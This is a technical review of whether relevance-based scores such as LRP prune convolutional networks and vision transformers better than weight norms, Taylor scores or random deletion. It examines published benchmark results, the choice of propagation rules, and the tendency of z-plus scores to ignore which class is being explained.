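| Gradient | 1, 4, 1, −0.5 | Only through which units are active | Yes | No |
| Activation × gradient, epsilon rule as ε → 0 | 0, 6, 3, −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taylor score (loss, before normalising) | Sizes of the row above, times 0.0009 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conductance, baseline (0, 0) | 0, 6, 3, −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
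| SInGE, up to a common factor | 0, 6.3, 3.2, 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron Shapley, removed units set to zero | 0, 6, 3, −2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A score can be unaffected by rescaling and still rank channels badly. Rescaling doesn't change APoZ, because a zero multiplied by ten is still zero, but APoZ doesn't distinguish B, which supplies most of the output, from D, which lowers it. The methods that give the four channels 0, 6, 3 and −2 agree here because the output is a plain weighted sum of the activations. In the wheel network, where the output isn't such a sum, activation times gradient gives A zero, while conductance and the Shapley value give it half.

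## Does ranking by relevance prune image networks better than ranking by weight norm?

Unlike the weight norm, LRP takes account of the data and the later layers, so one would expect it to find channels that are safer to delete. Yeom and colleagues made the first direct comparison in a paper they posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2021. They computed LRP scores with the z-plus rule and compared them with the weight norm, the gradient and the Taylor score. LRP did best in most of their tests, by a wide margin without retraining and often by a small margin with retraining. Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results.

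### The toy study

Yeom and colleagues began with three artificial datasets of points in a plane. Two of them, "moon" and "circle", have two classes, and the third has four. For each dataset, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons. They then drew new points as reference samples, scored all 3,000 neurons and deleted the lowest-scoring 1,000 in one step. Without retraining the network, they measured its accuracy on the training data. They repeated this procedure 50 times for each number of reference samples, from 1 to 200 per class.

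| Dataset | Intact | Weight norm | LRP, 1 sample per class | LRP, 5 samples | Taylor, 5 samples | Taylor, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 99.9% | 99.6% | 85.0% | 99.9% | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| Circle | 100% | 97.1% | 70.2% | 99.9% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| Four classes | 95.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 91.9% | 77.3% | 84.8% |

With one reference sample per class, the weight norm did far better than LRP. This is presumably because a single sample activates only some of the neurons that its class needs, and LRP gives every inactive neuron a score of zero. From five samples per class, LRP was ahead on all three datasets, but only by 0.3, 2.8 and 0.9 points. The Taylor and gradient scores did not match LRP even with 200 samples per class.

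Yeom and colleagues also tested the pruned networks on 500 new points per class with strong random noise added. LRP did best on two of the datasets, and the weight norm did best on the moon data.

### Two rankings with almost nothing in common

The weight norm and LRP preserved the networks about equally well, so Yeom and colleagues expected both methods to select mostly the same neurons. They compared the 250 neurons that each method ranked lowest, using ten reference samples per class for LRP. The share of neurons in both sets was 0.002 on the moon data, 0.033 on the circle data and 0.098 on the four-class data.

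Two sets of 250 drawn at random from 3,000 neurons would share a fraction of 0.083 of their neurons on average. On the four-class data, the two methods therefore agreed about as much as random rankings would, and they agreed less on the other two datasets. They agreed little more at the top of the ranking, where the overlaps were 0.083, 0.086 and 0.232.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every good score approximates one true ranking. LRP's success at pruning doesn't show that its scores are correct, because the weight norm also succeeds with a ranking that contradicts them. This may not matter to an engineer, who only needs to find a set of neurons that the network can work without, and a network with this much redundancy has many such sets. But finding that a pruned network still works doesn't establish which neurons a prediction depends on.

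The overlap figures, though, cover only the first 250 neurons, while the accuracy test removed 1,000. Two random sets of 1,000 would already have a third of their neurons in common. A large overlap also doesn't guarantee a similar result. On the moon and circle data, LRP and the Taylor score had about two thirds of their 1,000 deleted neurons in common, yet pruning by LRP left the networks almost intact and pruning by the Taylor score did not. The third that only the Taylor score deleted must have included neurons that the networks needed.

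The study also has no comparison with random deletion. The poor Taylor results show that deleting a third of the neurons can do serious harm, but not how much harm deleting a random third would do.

Yeom and colleagues attribute the Taylor score's failure to instability. When they drew a different set of ten reference samples per class, about half of the Taylor score's top 250 neurons stayed the same, compared with 93% or more for LRP. The lowest 250, which are deleted first, were fairly stable under both, so the instability mainly affected which neurons were kept. The researchers connect it with a ReLU network's gradient, which can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, while z-plus scores change continuously.

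They report a rank correlation of only about 0.15 between two LRP rankings from different reference samples, which doesn't fit this account well. If both ends of the ranking were as stable as they report and the middle were in random order, the correlation would be close to 0.4. Small local changes in the order, which is their explanation for the low value, would leave a much higher correlation.

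### Pruning image classifiers without fine-tuning

LRP's lead was much larger on real image classifiers. Yeom and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, picked three classes at random and removed the outputs for the other 997. They scored the channels on ten images per class, pruned in steps without retraining, and averaged the results over 20 random choices of classes. The table shows LRP's largest accuracy lead over each of the other scores, in percentage points.

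| Network | Over weight norm | Over Taylor | Over gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 27.1 | 9.6 | 28.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.3 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

These are the widest gaps at any pruning rate, so the typical gap was smaller. They are still large, because guessing among three classes already gives 33% accuracy, which leaves at most 67 points to gain.

The task favours scores that use data, because the weight norm is the same whichever three classes the user wants. But access to data can't fully explain LRP's advantage, because the Taylor and gradient scores used the same 30 images and still fell further behind LRP on both ResNets than the weight norm did.

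The starting point of the backward pass may have contributed to the difference between the Taylor and LRP results. These networks easily tell three classes apart, and confidently classified images barely affect a loss-based score, so a few uncertain images could have determined most of the Taylor ranking. LRP started from 1 for every image, so all 30 counted equally.

In another test, Yeom and colleagues adapted AlexNet, VGG-16 and the two ResNets to tell cats from dogs, again with ten images per class and no retraining. As the pruning rate rose, accuracy stayed close to 100% with LRP but dropped significantly with the other scores. In 2 of the 20 repetitions, however, VGG-16's accuracy with LRP dropped when about half of the filters were gone and recovered after more were removed. They investigated this but found no explanation.

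Both tasks need far less capacity than the network has. To check that the result wasn't peculiar to cats and dogs, the researchers pruned ResNet-50 for three other two-way problems, each combining two datasets of aircraft, birds or cars. With every score, they could remove some filters without a notable loss. The choice of score therefore matters mainly at high pruning rates, and these tests don't show how LRP would do on a task that uses most of the network.

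### Pruning with fine-tuning

Yeom and colleagues also tested the more common procedure of retraining the network after each round of pruning. They first adapted the ImageNet networks to five smaller datasets, then removed 5% of the original filters at a time and fine-tuned after every step. The table gives test accuracy at the pruning rates they chose for comparison.

| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Intact | Weight norm | Taylor | LRP |
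|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.59% | 82.07% | 83.00% | 83.99% |
| VGG-16, Event 8 | 55% | 95.95% | 90.19% | 91.79% | 93.29% |
| VGG-16, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 99.36% | 97.90% | 97.54% | 98.24% |
| VGG-16, Oxford Flower 102 | 70% | 82.26% | 71.84% | 72.11% | 74.59% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.04% | 93.36% | 93.29% | 93.42% |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.28% | 80.17% | 80.26% | 85.38% |
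| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.17% | 88.27% | 87.55% | 94.22% |
| ResNet-50, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.42% | 97.02% | 96.33% | 98.03% |

LRP came first in every row, but its lead over the weight norm ranged from 0.06 to 6 percentage points. The smallest lead, on CIFAR-10, is 6 of the 10,000 test images. All three pruned networks did better there than the intact one, so this case hardly tests the rankings. On Cats & Dogs, VGG-16's lead of 0.34 points is about 7 of 2,023 images. With AlexNet on the same dataset, the weight norm led by 95.86% to 95.81%. The table gives one figure per case and no range over repeated runs, so differences this small are weak evidence that either ranking is better.

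The leads of 5.2 and 6 points on ResNet-50 are harder to dismiss. Yeom and colleagues expected all the scores to give similar results after fine-tuning, because a network can recover as long as it has the capacity. ResNet-50 evidently hadn't recovered fully.

Removing the same number of filters doesn't save the same amount of computation, which also complicates the comparison with the Taylor score. After pruning for Scene 15, VGG-16 needed 6.94 billion multiplications per image with LRP and 4.66 billion with the Taylor score. Across the five datasets, VGG-16 needed between 22% and 89% more computation when pruned with LRP than with the Taylor score.

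This is because LRP removed more filters from the late layers, while the Taylor score removed more from the early ones, where each filter slides over a much larger grid. In VGG-16, a filter in the second convolutional layer takes about 29 million multiplications per image, and one in the last takes about 0.9 million. An engineer who wants speed could therefore save as much computation by deleting fewer filters with the Taylor score, and accuracy might then be as high as with LRP. LRP did better for making the file small, since its VGG-16 had the fewest parameters on every dataset except CIFAR-10.

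This objection doesn't apply to the weight norm. Pruning by weight norm also removed mostly late filters, as LRP did, but in every row of the table the resulting network needed more computation and was less accurate than the one pruned with LRP.

### Random channels after retraining

Before anyone had tried LRP for pruning, researchers had begun to doubt that the choice of score matters once a network is retrained. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) compared pruning by several scores with deleting filters at random. They pruned VGG-16 one layer at a time, starting from the last convolutional layer, and retrained it for one pass through the data after each layer. They then retrained the whole network for 12 passes over a tenth of ImageNet. Before pruning, the network's accuracy was 69%.

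| Score | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| L1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Share of zeros (APoZ) | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| Gradient size | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only pruning by L1 norm did clearly better than random deletion, by about two points. When Mittal and colleagues retrained on all of ImageNet after removing half of the filters, the gap shrank to 0.6 points (67.6% versus 67.0%). On ResNet-50, random deletion did slightly better than the L1 norm at every pruning rate.

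They ran a test much like Yeom and colleagues' adaptation to a few classes, but with fine-tuning. They pruned VGG-16 for 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and one of the scores they tested averaged the size of the gradient over images of those classes only. Removing half of the filters by this score gave an accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 82.0% for random deletion and 82.3% for the L1 norm. Tailoring the score to the task didn't help here, though the gradient alone is a poor choice for this because it ignores how active a channel is.

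Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy after pruning each layer and before retraining. Random deletion did no more harm than the other scores except in the first four layers, where pruning by L1 norm did less harm. They had already retrained after pruning the later layers, so damage did not build up over the 13 layers as it would when pruning a whole network without fine-tuning.

*Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) likewise reports that choosing channels at random generally works as well as choosing them by L1 norm, particularly when the network keeps most of its channels. Mittal and colleagues accept that a network cannot always recover from pruning, and mention removing 90% of the filters as an obvious limit.

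In *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022) chose at random how many channels each layer would keep and used a score to decide which ones. They compared six scores, including the L1 and L2 norms, the Taylor score, and one that measures removal damage directly by switching off one channel at a time and recording how much the output probabilities change. For each score, they sampled 100 designs, adjusted the remaining weights so that the feature maps matched the original ones, and fine-tuned the most accurate design.

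Even measuring the damage directly had no advantage. With ResNet-50's computation cut to about 70% on ImageNet, the error was 24.66% with measured damage, 24.77% with the L1 norm, 24.33% with the L2 norm and 24.69% with the Taylor score. At half the computation, ResNet-18's error ranged from 34.50% to 35.34% over the six scores, which ranked in a different order. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 for 100 passes through the data instead of 25 lowered its error by 0.75 points, more than the choice of score did.

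Neither study tested LRP, so it could still have done better. But most importance scores are meant to approximate measured damage. If ranking channels by measured damage itself makes no difference after fine-tuning, a closer approximation is unlikely to help much under the same conditions.

### Training the pruned network from scratch

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018), Liu, Sun and colleagues kept only the shape of a pruned network, meaning the number of channels in each layer, and trained it from scratch with new random weights. With this method, the score has no effect if an engineer decides in advance how many channels each layer will keep, because the resulting network has the same shape whichever channels the score selects.

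Liu, Sun and colleagues pruned ResNet-34 by L1 norm and compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on ImageNet. The smaller of two pruned versions reached 72.29% accuracy with fine-tuning. Trained from scratch, it reached 72.55% with as many epochs as the large network, and 72.91% with a longer schedule meant to match the large network's training computation. Other structured pruning methods gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that the "important" weights of a large network are typically not useful to the small one.

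Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, pointing out that Liu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned for only 20 passes at a very low learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights). They repeated the comparison with ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes, removing half of the filters in the layers they pruned. Training from scratch reached 82.9% accuracy, while pruning and then fine-tuning at a high learning rate reached 85.5%. Each method used 120 passes in total.

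Whether pruning beat training from scratch depended on how the two were compared. When both networks followed the same overall learning-rate schedule, pruning led by only a point. When both had the same total computation and kept only 5% of the filters, training from scratch led by 0.9 points. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that fine-tuning beats training from scratch if the learning rate is suitable, and the tests in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) favour fine-tuning too, most clearly on ImageNet.

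Most of the later evidence therefore favours keeping the trained weights, but it doesn't show that choosing them carefully matters. A network may benefit from starting with trained channels even if almost any selection of them would work, as the experiments with random deletion suggest.

The learning rate also matters when interpreting Yeom and colleagues' fine-tuning results. Wang, Qin and colleagues removed 95% of the filters from ResNet-34 by L1 norm and fine-tuned it for 60 passes. Accuracy was 70.5% at a low learning rate and 77.8% at a rate ten times as high. With 180 extra passes, the low rate reached 77.3%, so most of the gap had come from stopping too early.

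The training schedule alone made a difference of seven points, which is larger than any lead LRP had over the weight norm in the table above. LRP may have led on ResNet-50 because it kept better channels, or because its networks started closer to a good solution and needed less retraining. If the second explanation is right, the lead would shrink with longer fine-tuning, as the L1 norm's lead over random deletion did for Mittal and colleagues. LRP's lead would still be useful to anyone who can't retrain for long.

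### Does low damage predict the accuracy after retraining?

In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) tested the assumption behind most pruning scores that the selection causing the least immediate damage will also give the best network after retraining. They trained 37,000 models. For each type of network, they typically removed half of the filters in every layer, recorded the training loss right after pruning, retrained the network and measured its performance on test data.

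They compared the two orderings with Kendall's correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pruned networks, $C$ the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order, and $D$ the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 when the orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Feng and colleagues counted the assumption as valid if the loss after pruning and the final test loss had a correlation above 0.2 that was statistically significant, which is a lenient standard.

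In a very small network for recognising handwritten digits, they could try every possible selection of filters. For larger networks, they drew selections at random, often about a thousand. The correlation was already negligible for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, a small network by current standards, and it was also negligible for larger image classifiers on ImageNet. They attribute the change since the 1980s mainly to harder tasks.

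This is the most systematic evidence that the choice of channels matters little after retraining, but random selections are a limited test of whether a good score helps. Few of them will be close to the best selection, so most of the comparisons are between networks that pruning has badly damaged. A score that finds an unusually harmless selection might still produce a better network after retraining, even if the loss doesn't predict which of two mediocre selections will recover better.

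### Comparisons by other researchers

Much of the favourable evidence for LRP comes from the people who developed it. Alexander Binder, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek worked on both the original LRP paper and Yeom and colleagues' study, and Samek worked on the later pruning study by Hatefi and colleagues, who tuned the propagation rules. Researchers know best how to get good results from their own method and may put less effort into the alternatives, though the shared authorship is no reason to distrust the numbers.

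Freitas (2023) ran a small independent test for an undergraduate thesis in Brazil, *Poda Estruturada de Redes Neurais Profundas*. He pruned MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on CIFAR-10, comparing LRP with conductance, weight size and random deletion. He removed between 50% and 90% of the filters in each layer, retrained the network, and ran each case three times.

When he removed the filters all at once, weight size gave higher accuracy than LRP up to a pruning rate of 80%. At 90%, accuracy with weight size dropped sharply and LRP was ahead, but LRP's results varied widely between runs. Conductance did best throughout, though at the lower pruning rates all four methods, including random deletion, were about equal. The thesis is modest evidence, because the intact network had an accuracy of only 75% and there were only three runs. Its results are consistent with the other studies'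 finding that the choice of score makes little difference at moderate pruning rates with retraining.

Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) ran a larger comparison without fine-tuning in *C-SWAP*, a British Machine Vision Conference paper. They work for the company Thales and were promoting their own pruning method. They pruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (an image classifier built from attention and dense blocks) on ten ImageNet classes. For LRP, they used Hatefi and colleagues' tuned approach.

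They increased the share of parameters pruned from 0 to 100% and measured the area under the accuracy curve. At every pruning rate, a network with perfect accuracy would score 100, and one with chance accuracy on ten classes would score 10. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 34.2 |
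| Weight size | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 40.1 |
| LRP | 65.6 | 18.2 | No result | 36.9 |
| Conductance | 61.5 | 22.4 | 27.1 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 44.0 |
| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 |

LRP did far better than weight size on ResNet-18, as in Yeom and colleagues' tests, but worse on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. Bauvin and colleagues give LRP an average of 40.3, among the highest apart from their own method, but that average leaves out MobileNetV2, on which every method except C-SWAP scored below 30. Over the three networks with an LRP result, LRP averages 40.2, weight size 30.0 and conductance 44.0, and LRP's advantage over weight size comes entirely from ResNet-18.

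Weight size was a weak baseline in some of these tests. On ResNet-50, random deletion beat it by almost seven points. *A novel channel pruning method for deep neural network compression* (2018) also found that, when pruning single layers on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, removing the filters with the smallest sum of weights was worse than removing random ones. The original L1-norm paper had found the opposite in most layers of VGG-16. Beating the weight norm therefore doesn't always show much, and Yeom and colleagues' results would be easier to judge if they had included random deletion.

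The ResNet-50 result conflicts with their earlier finding that LRP was up to 30 points ahead of the weight norm on the same type of network. Bauvin and colleagues suggest that some attribution methods are too specific to single classes to judge a channel's overall value in a complex network. They also argue that earlier work with LRP masked neurons by setting their outputs to zero, whereas their own study physically removed them. In a network with skip connections, physically removing one channel can force the removal of matching channels in other blocks, and a single channel's score doesn't measure the effect of losing the whole group.

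The studies also differ in when they scored the channels. Yeom and colleagues rescored the remaining channels after every 5% they removed. Bauvin and colleagues computed each attribution ranking once, on the intact network, and used it for all the pruning. A ranking computed once misses channels that become essential later, as B does in the wheel network after A is deleted.

C-SWAP works backwards from the last layer, cutting one channel's outgoing connections at a time and testing whether the probability of the correct class changes significantly for any class. If the change is insignificant or the network improves, C-SWAP deletes the channel at once, so it makes every later measurement on the already pruned network. It leaves the channels whose removal does harm until last and ranks them by the size of their effect.

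Bauvin and colleagues also used the same measure of damage to rank channels once, before any pruning. This ranking averaged 39.7 over the four networks, about the same as conductance and integrated gradients, while C-SWAP averaged 67.5. On ResNet-50, the ranking scored 42.3 and C-SWAP scored 80.3. Measuring the damage again during pruning improved the results far more than replacing one attribution score with another. They say C-SWAP takes no more computation than pruning by an attribution ranking, because it measures and deletes in the same run. However, a layer with 2,048 neurons takes about 50 minutes, and they note that much wider layers become computationally demanding.

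## How much does the result depend on the propagation rule and the reference samples?

LRP did well in some of these comparisons and badly in others, perhaps partly because researchers used different versions of it. Scoring channels with LRP means choosing a propagation rule for each layer, deciding whether the sign of a score counts, and picking the reference samples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that papers leave unstated, including modified backward rules.

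Yeom and colleagues used the z-plus rule in every layer, without tuning it. In a 2024 workshop paper, Hatefi and colleagues studied how much LRP-based pruning improves when the rules are chosen for pruning.

### Searching for the best rules

Hatefi and colleagues divided each network into four parts, which were the first quarter of the hidden layers, the last quarter, the hidden layers in between, and the final dense layers. They could give each part its own rule and rank channels by signed or absolute relevance. With the four rules they describe (epsilon, alpha-beta, gamma and z-plus), a convolutional network has 512 possible combinations. Transformers have more, because the softmax in the attention blocks also needs a rule. The researchers narrowed the options with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, and then tested the remaining combinations one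 by one.

They looked for the combination with the largest area under the accuracy curve, which they computed as the average accuracy at 20 pruning rates:

$$A = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=0}^{19} \text{acc}(5i\%).$$

The task was much the same as in the earlier study. For each of 20 random seeds, the researchers restricted an ImageNet network to three classes, scored its channels on ten training images per class, and pruned it without fine-tuning. The table shows the highest pruning rate at which each network kept 95% of its original accuracy, with an uncertainty of ±3 percentage points. The "input recipe" is a combination of rules that others had recommended for explaining which pixels matter.

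| Network | Tuned LRP | Input recipe | Z-plus | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 26% | 23% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 28% | 23% | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| ResNet-18 | 41% | 40% | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| Vision transformer, linear layers | 57% | 51% | 48% | 33% | 26% |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66% | 51% | 44% | 39% | 47% |

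On ResNet-18, switching from random deletion to z-plus raised the pruning rate by 13 points, and switching from z-plus to the tuned rules raised it by another 23. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the decision to use LRP. On VGG-16 without batch normalisation, the pruning rate was only five points higher with the tuned rules than with z-plus, which is less convincing given the uncertainty.

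For three of the four convolutional networks, the best combination was the epsilon rule in every layer. ResNet-18 differed only in its final dense layer, where the alpha-beta rule did best. Hatefi and colleagues tuned the rules on ImageNet's validation images and describe no separate test set, so the figures for the tuned rules may be slightly too high. But overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the combination is simple and works on several networks.

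The vision transformer needed more complicated combinations. Using the epsilon rule everywhere came close to the tuned result for attention heads (64%) but not for the linear layers (49%).

Z-plus and integrated gradients both allowed fewer attention heads to be deleted than random choice did. Z-plus was three points behind random choice, which is within the uncertainty, and integrated gradients was eight points behind. However, the areas under the curve were almost equal, at 0.74 for z-plus, 0.75 for integrated gradients and 0.76 for random deletion, compared with 0.85 for the tuned rules. Neither z-plus nor integrated gradients appears to have ranked the heads better than chance.

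The table above gives the transformer's tuned pruning rates as 66% for heads and 57% for linear layers, but an appendix to the paper swaps them. The table's order is more plausible for the heads, because at 57% the tuned rules would have done worse there than the untuned epsilon rule.

Hatefi and colleagues left weight norms and activations out of their comparison because, they said, Yeom and colleagues had already shown attribution methods to be far better. But Yeom and colleagues tested only convolutional image classifiers, so their results didn't justify leaving weight size out of the transformer tests. Bauvin and colleagues later found that weight size beat LRP on both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Hatefi and colleagues' 2024 results therefore show that some LRP rules are better than others, but not that tuned LRP beats the weight norm.

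The high pruning rates also depend on the task being easy. When the convolutional networks had to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they could lose only a few percent of their parameters before accuracy fell noticeably. The vision transformer could lose up to 20% of its heads or of its linear-layer channels. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that this is because it has about 46,000 such channels, roughly ten times as many as most of the convolutional networks. Attribution also beat random deletion most clearly on the simpler tasks, where many channels serve only classes the task no longer includes.

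### Why channels near zero should go first

In every tuned combination, the best ranking used absolute relevance, so channels with scores near zero were removed first and those with strongly negative scores were kept. Changing only this setting shifted the area under the curve by 0.12 on VGG-16 and 0.205 on ResNet-50.

Hatefi and colleagues note that channels with relevance near zero contribute little in either direction. A channel that lowers the score of the correct class may still be useful if it lowers a rival class's score by more. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 7 and a rival class has 5, and a channel contributes −2 to the first and −5 to the second. Its relevance for the correct class is −2, so a signed ranking would delete it early. Removing the channel changes the logits to 9 and 10, and the network picks the wrong class.

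Absolute relevance keeps this channel because of the −2 it contributes to the correct logit, but the score still leaves out the −5 it contributes to the rival's logit. If the channel had contributed 0 to the correct logit, both rankings would have marked it irrelevant on this picture. Reference samples from the rival class help because LRP then explains the rival's logit too, but only on pictures where the rival is the right answer.

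### Explaining pixels and ranking channels are different tasks

For the convolutional networks, the rules that best explain an input were nearly as good for pruning as the tuned rules. One might expect this, because researchers usually judge an explanation by deleting or altering pixels in order of relevance and watching the output, and pruning does much the same with channels.

For the vision transformer, the input recipe came from Achtibat and colleagues and relies largely on the gamma rule. With it, the share of heads that could be deleted was 15 points lower than with the rules tuned for pruning. But when Hatefi and colleagues compared the two on pixels, using about 1,000 images, the input recipe gave cleaner and more accurate maps than the tuned rules, whose maps were noisy.

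Noise may matter less for channels than for pixels. Relevance has passed through fewer layers when it reaches a channel in the middle of the network, and a channel's score, unlike a pixel's, is summed over many positions. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each feature map has 196 positions. If the errors at these positions were independent, summing would multiply the signal by 196 but the typical error by only 14, making the relative error 14 times smaller than at a single position.

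The gamma rule favors positive contributions, which makes a map easier to read but shrinks the scores of channels that lower the output. Those channels can be worth keeping, so shrinking their scores may be another reason why the input recipe pruned the transformer less well, though the experiments don't isolate this effect.

### Z-plus scores that barely depend on the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, raise a more basic objection to z-plus. They argue that its scores in the early layers of a deep network depend very little on which class the user asked about.

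One can write each step of the backward pass as a matrix whose columns give the shares that each upper unit sends to the units below. Under z-plus, no share is negative, and each column adds up to 1. Suppose every layer has two units. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%. If the explanation of class 1 starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and that of class 2 with all of it on the second, the first unit's share changes as follows:

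| Layers passed | Explaining class 1 | Explaining class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 56.7% |

Each layer mixes the relevance a little more, and after four layers the two explanations are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches the form $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting relevance $v$, this gives

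$$Cv = (\gamma\cdot v)\,c.$$

The starting relevance then affects only the overall size of the scores, while their pattern, $c$, is always the same.

Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each unit sent 150% of its relevance to the unit directly below and −50% to the other, the difference between the two explanations would double at every layer. Noise can grow the same way under the basic rule, which in a ReLU network equals activation times gradient. The alpha-beta rule also allows negative shares, but Sixt and colleagues found it still converged at the common setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$.

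They tested the effect on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In one experiment, they explained a random class instead of the correct one. The methods that converge, including z-plus, produced almost the same map as for the correct class, with a similarity very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In another, they started the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors and compared the results at each position of a feature map. Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine similarity under z-plus exceeded 0.999999 by the first layer. This second test applies directly to channel scores because each vector it compares lists the relevance of all the channels at one position.

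Two things may explain why z-plus pruned so well in Yeom and colleagues' tests, though none of the pruning studies tested either directly. First, the shares depend on the activations, so the scores still reflect the reference images even if they hardly reflect the chosen output. A filter that stays inactive on pictures of cats and dogs gets no relevance from them, whichever logit LRP starts from. This may be enough for an engineer adapting a network to a few classes. Second, the mixing builds up gradually, so it should least affect the late layers, which is where LRP removed most filters. Early filters tend to detect edges and textures that many classes need, so a score that ignores the class may do little harm there.

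The objection matters more for interpretation. A high z-plus score for an early channel suggests that the network used that channel on this picture, but it is poor evidence that the channel favoured "cat" over "dog". Sixt and colleagues make a similar distinction for pixels. They accept that class-insensitive maps may be adequate for some medical images, where local features are predictive and the picture contains no competing evidence.

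Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* of why such scores need not depend on the later weights to do well when researchers delete high-scoring pixels. They show that removing negative terms from the backward pass makes the result resemble the input. In a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, the result is approximately proportional to the input. They argue that these rules recover the input information that passes through the active units rather than scoring each input's effect on the decision.

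They also report a criticism of the common test in which researchers replace a network's later weights with random ones and check whether the explanation changes. Randomising the weights from the output downwards tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so units with large activations keep making large contributions, and the explanation may legitimately stay similar. This criticism doesn't apply to the test of explaining a different class, because that test doesn't change any weights.

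### Why did the epsilon rule win when the Taylor score had lost?

The 2024 results seem to contradict the earlier ones. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with a tiny $\varepsilon$ nearly equals activation times gradient. The Taylor score uses the same product, but it performed worse than z-plus in Yeom and colleagues' tests. In the 2024 study, the epsilon rule performed better than z-plus on every convolutional network. Neither paper resolves this discrepancy, so the explanations below are inferences from how the scores work.

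The epsilon rule's advantage over z-plus probably comes from channels that lower the output. Under the epsilon rule, ranking by absolute relevance keeps these channels longer than inactive ones, while z-plus can score both at zero. If switching to signed scores lowered the area under the curve, the epsilon rule would have fallen from 0.61 to about 0.49 on VGG-16 and from 0.72 to about 0.51 on ResNet-50, below z-plus's 0.58 and 0.67. The epsilon rule's lead may therefore depend entirely on using absolute values.

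The input recipe could show which layers make z-plus perform poorly, but the papers disagree about what the recipe is. Hatefi and colleagues describe it as z-plus in the dense layers and epsilon in all the others. The recipe nearly matched the tuned rules on both ResNets, so if their description is right, z-plus hurts the results when it is used in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues describe the same published recipe as the basic rule in the dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones. If the pruning experiments used that version, favouring positive contributions in the convolutional layers would be fairly harmless as long as the last layer kept the negative evidence.

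The two studies may also have used z-plus differently. Yeom and colleagues rescored the channels after each round of pruning and started from a relevance of 1 for every image. The later method, as described, ranks the channels once and usually starts from the logit. Z-plus might have done better in the 2024 study under Yeom and colleagues' procedure.

As for the Taylor score, it differs from the epsilon rule in at least three ways that could have hurt it.

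Using the loss gradient lets a few uncertain images dominate the average. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% on 29 images and 60% on the thirtieth, the thirtieth has about 93% of the total weight, so the 30 reference samples are little better than one.

The published Taylor score also takes the absolute value on each image before averaging, whereas the epsilon ranking averages first. Keeping the sign lets random errors cancel. For example, one channel might have a true average contribution of 0.5 and another 0, both with noise of standard deviation 1 from image to image. Over 30 images, the signed averages would be about 0.5 and 0, each with a typical error of 0.18, so the ranking would nearly always be right. The averages of the absolute values would be about 0.90 and 0.80, with typical errors of about 0.11, so the ranking would often be wrong. This would fit the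 finding that about half of the Taylor score's top-ranked neurons changed with a new set of samples. Averaging first can also cancel real effects, but it may still be the better choice when samples are few and gradients are noisy.

The third difference is that Taylor scores are normalised separately in each layer, which fails in networks with skip connections. Yeom and colleagues' pruning procedure allows for a normalisation step. If they normalised the Taylor scores layer by layer, as published, this could explain why the Taylor score trailed LRP by at most 10 points on VGG-16 but by more than 50 on both ResNets, which have skip connections.

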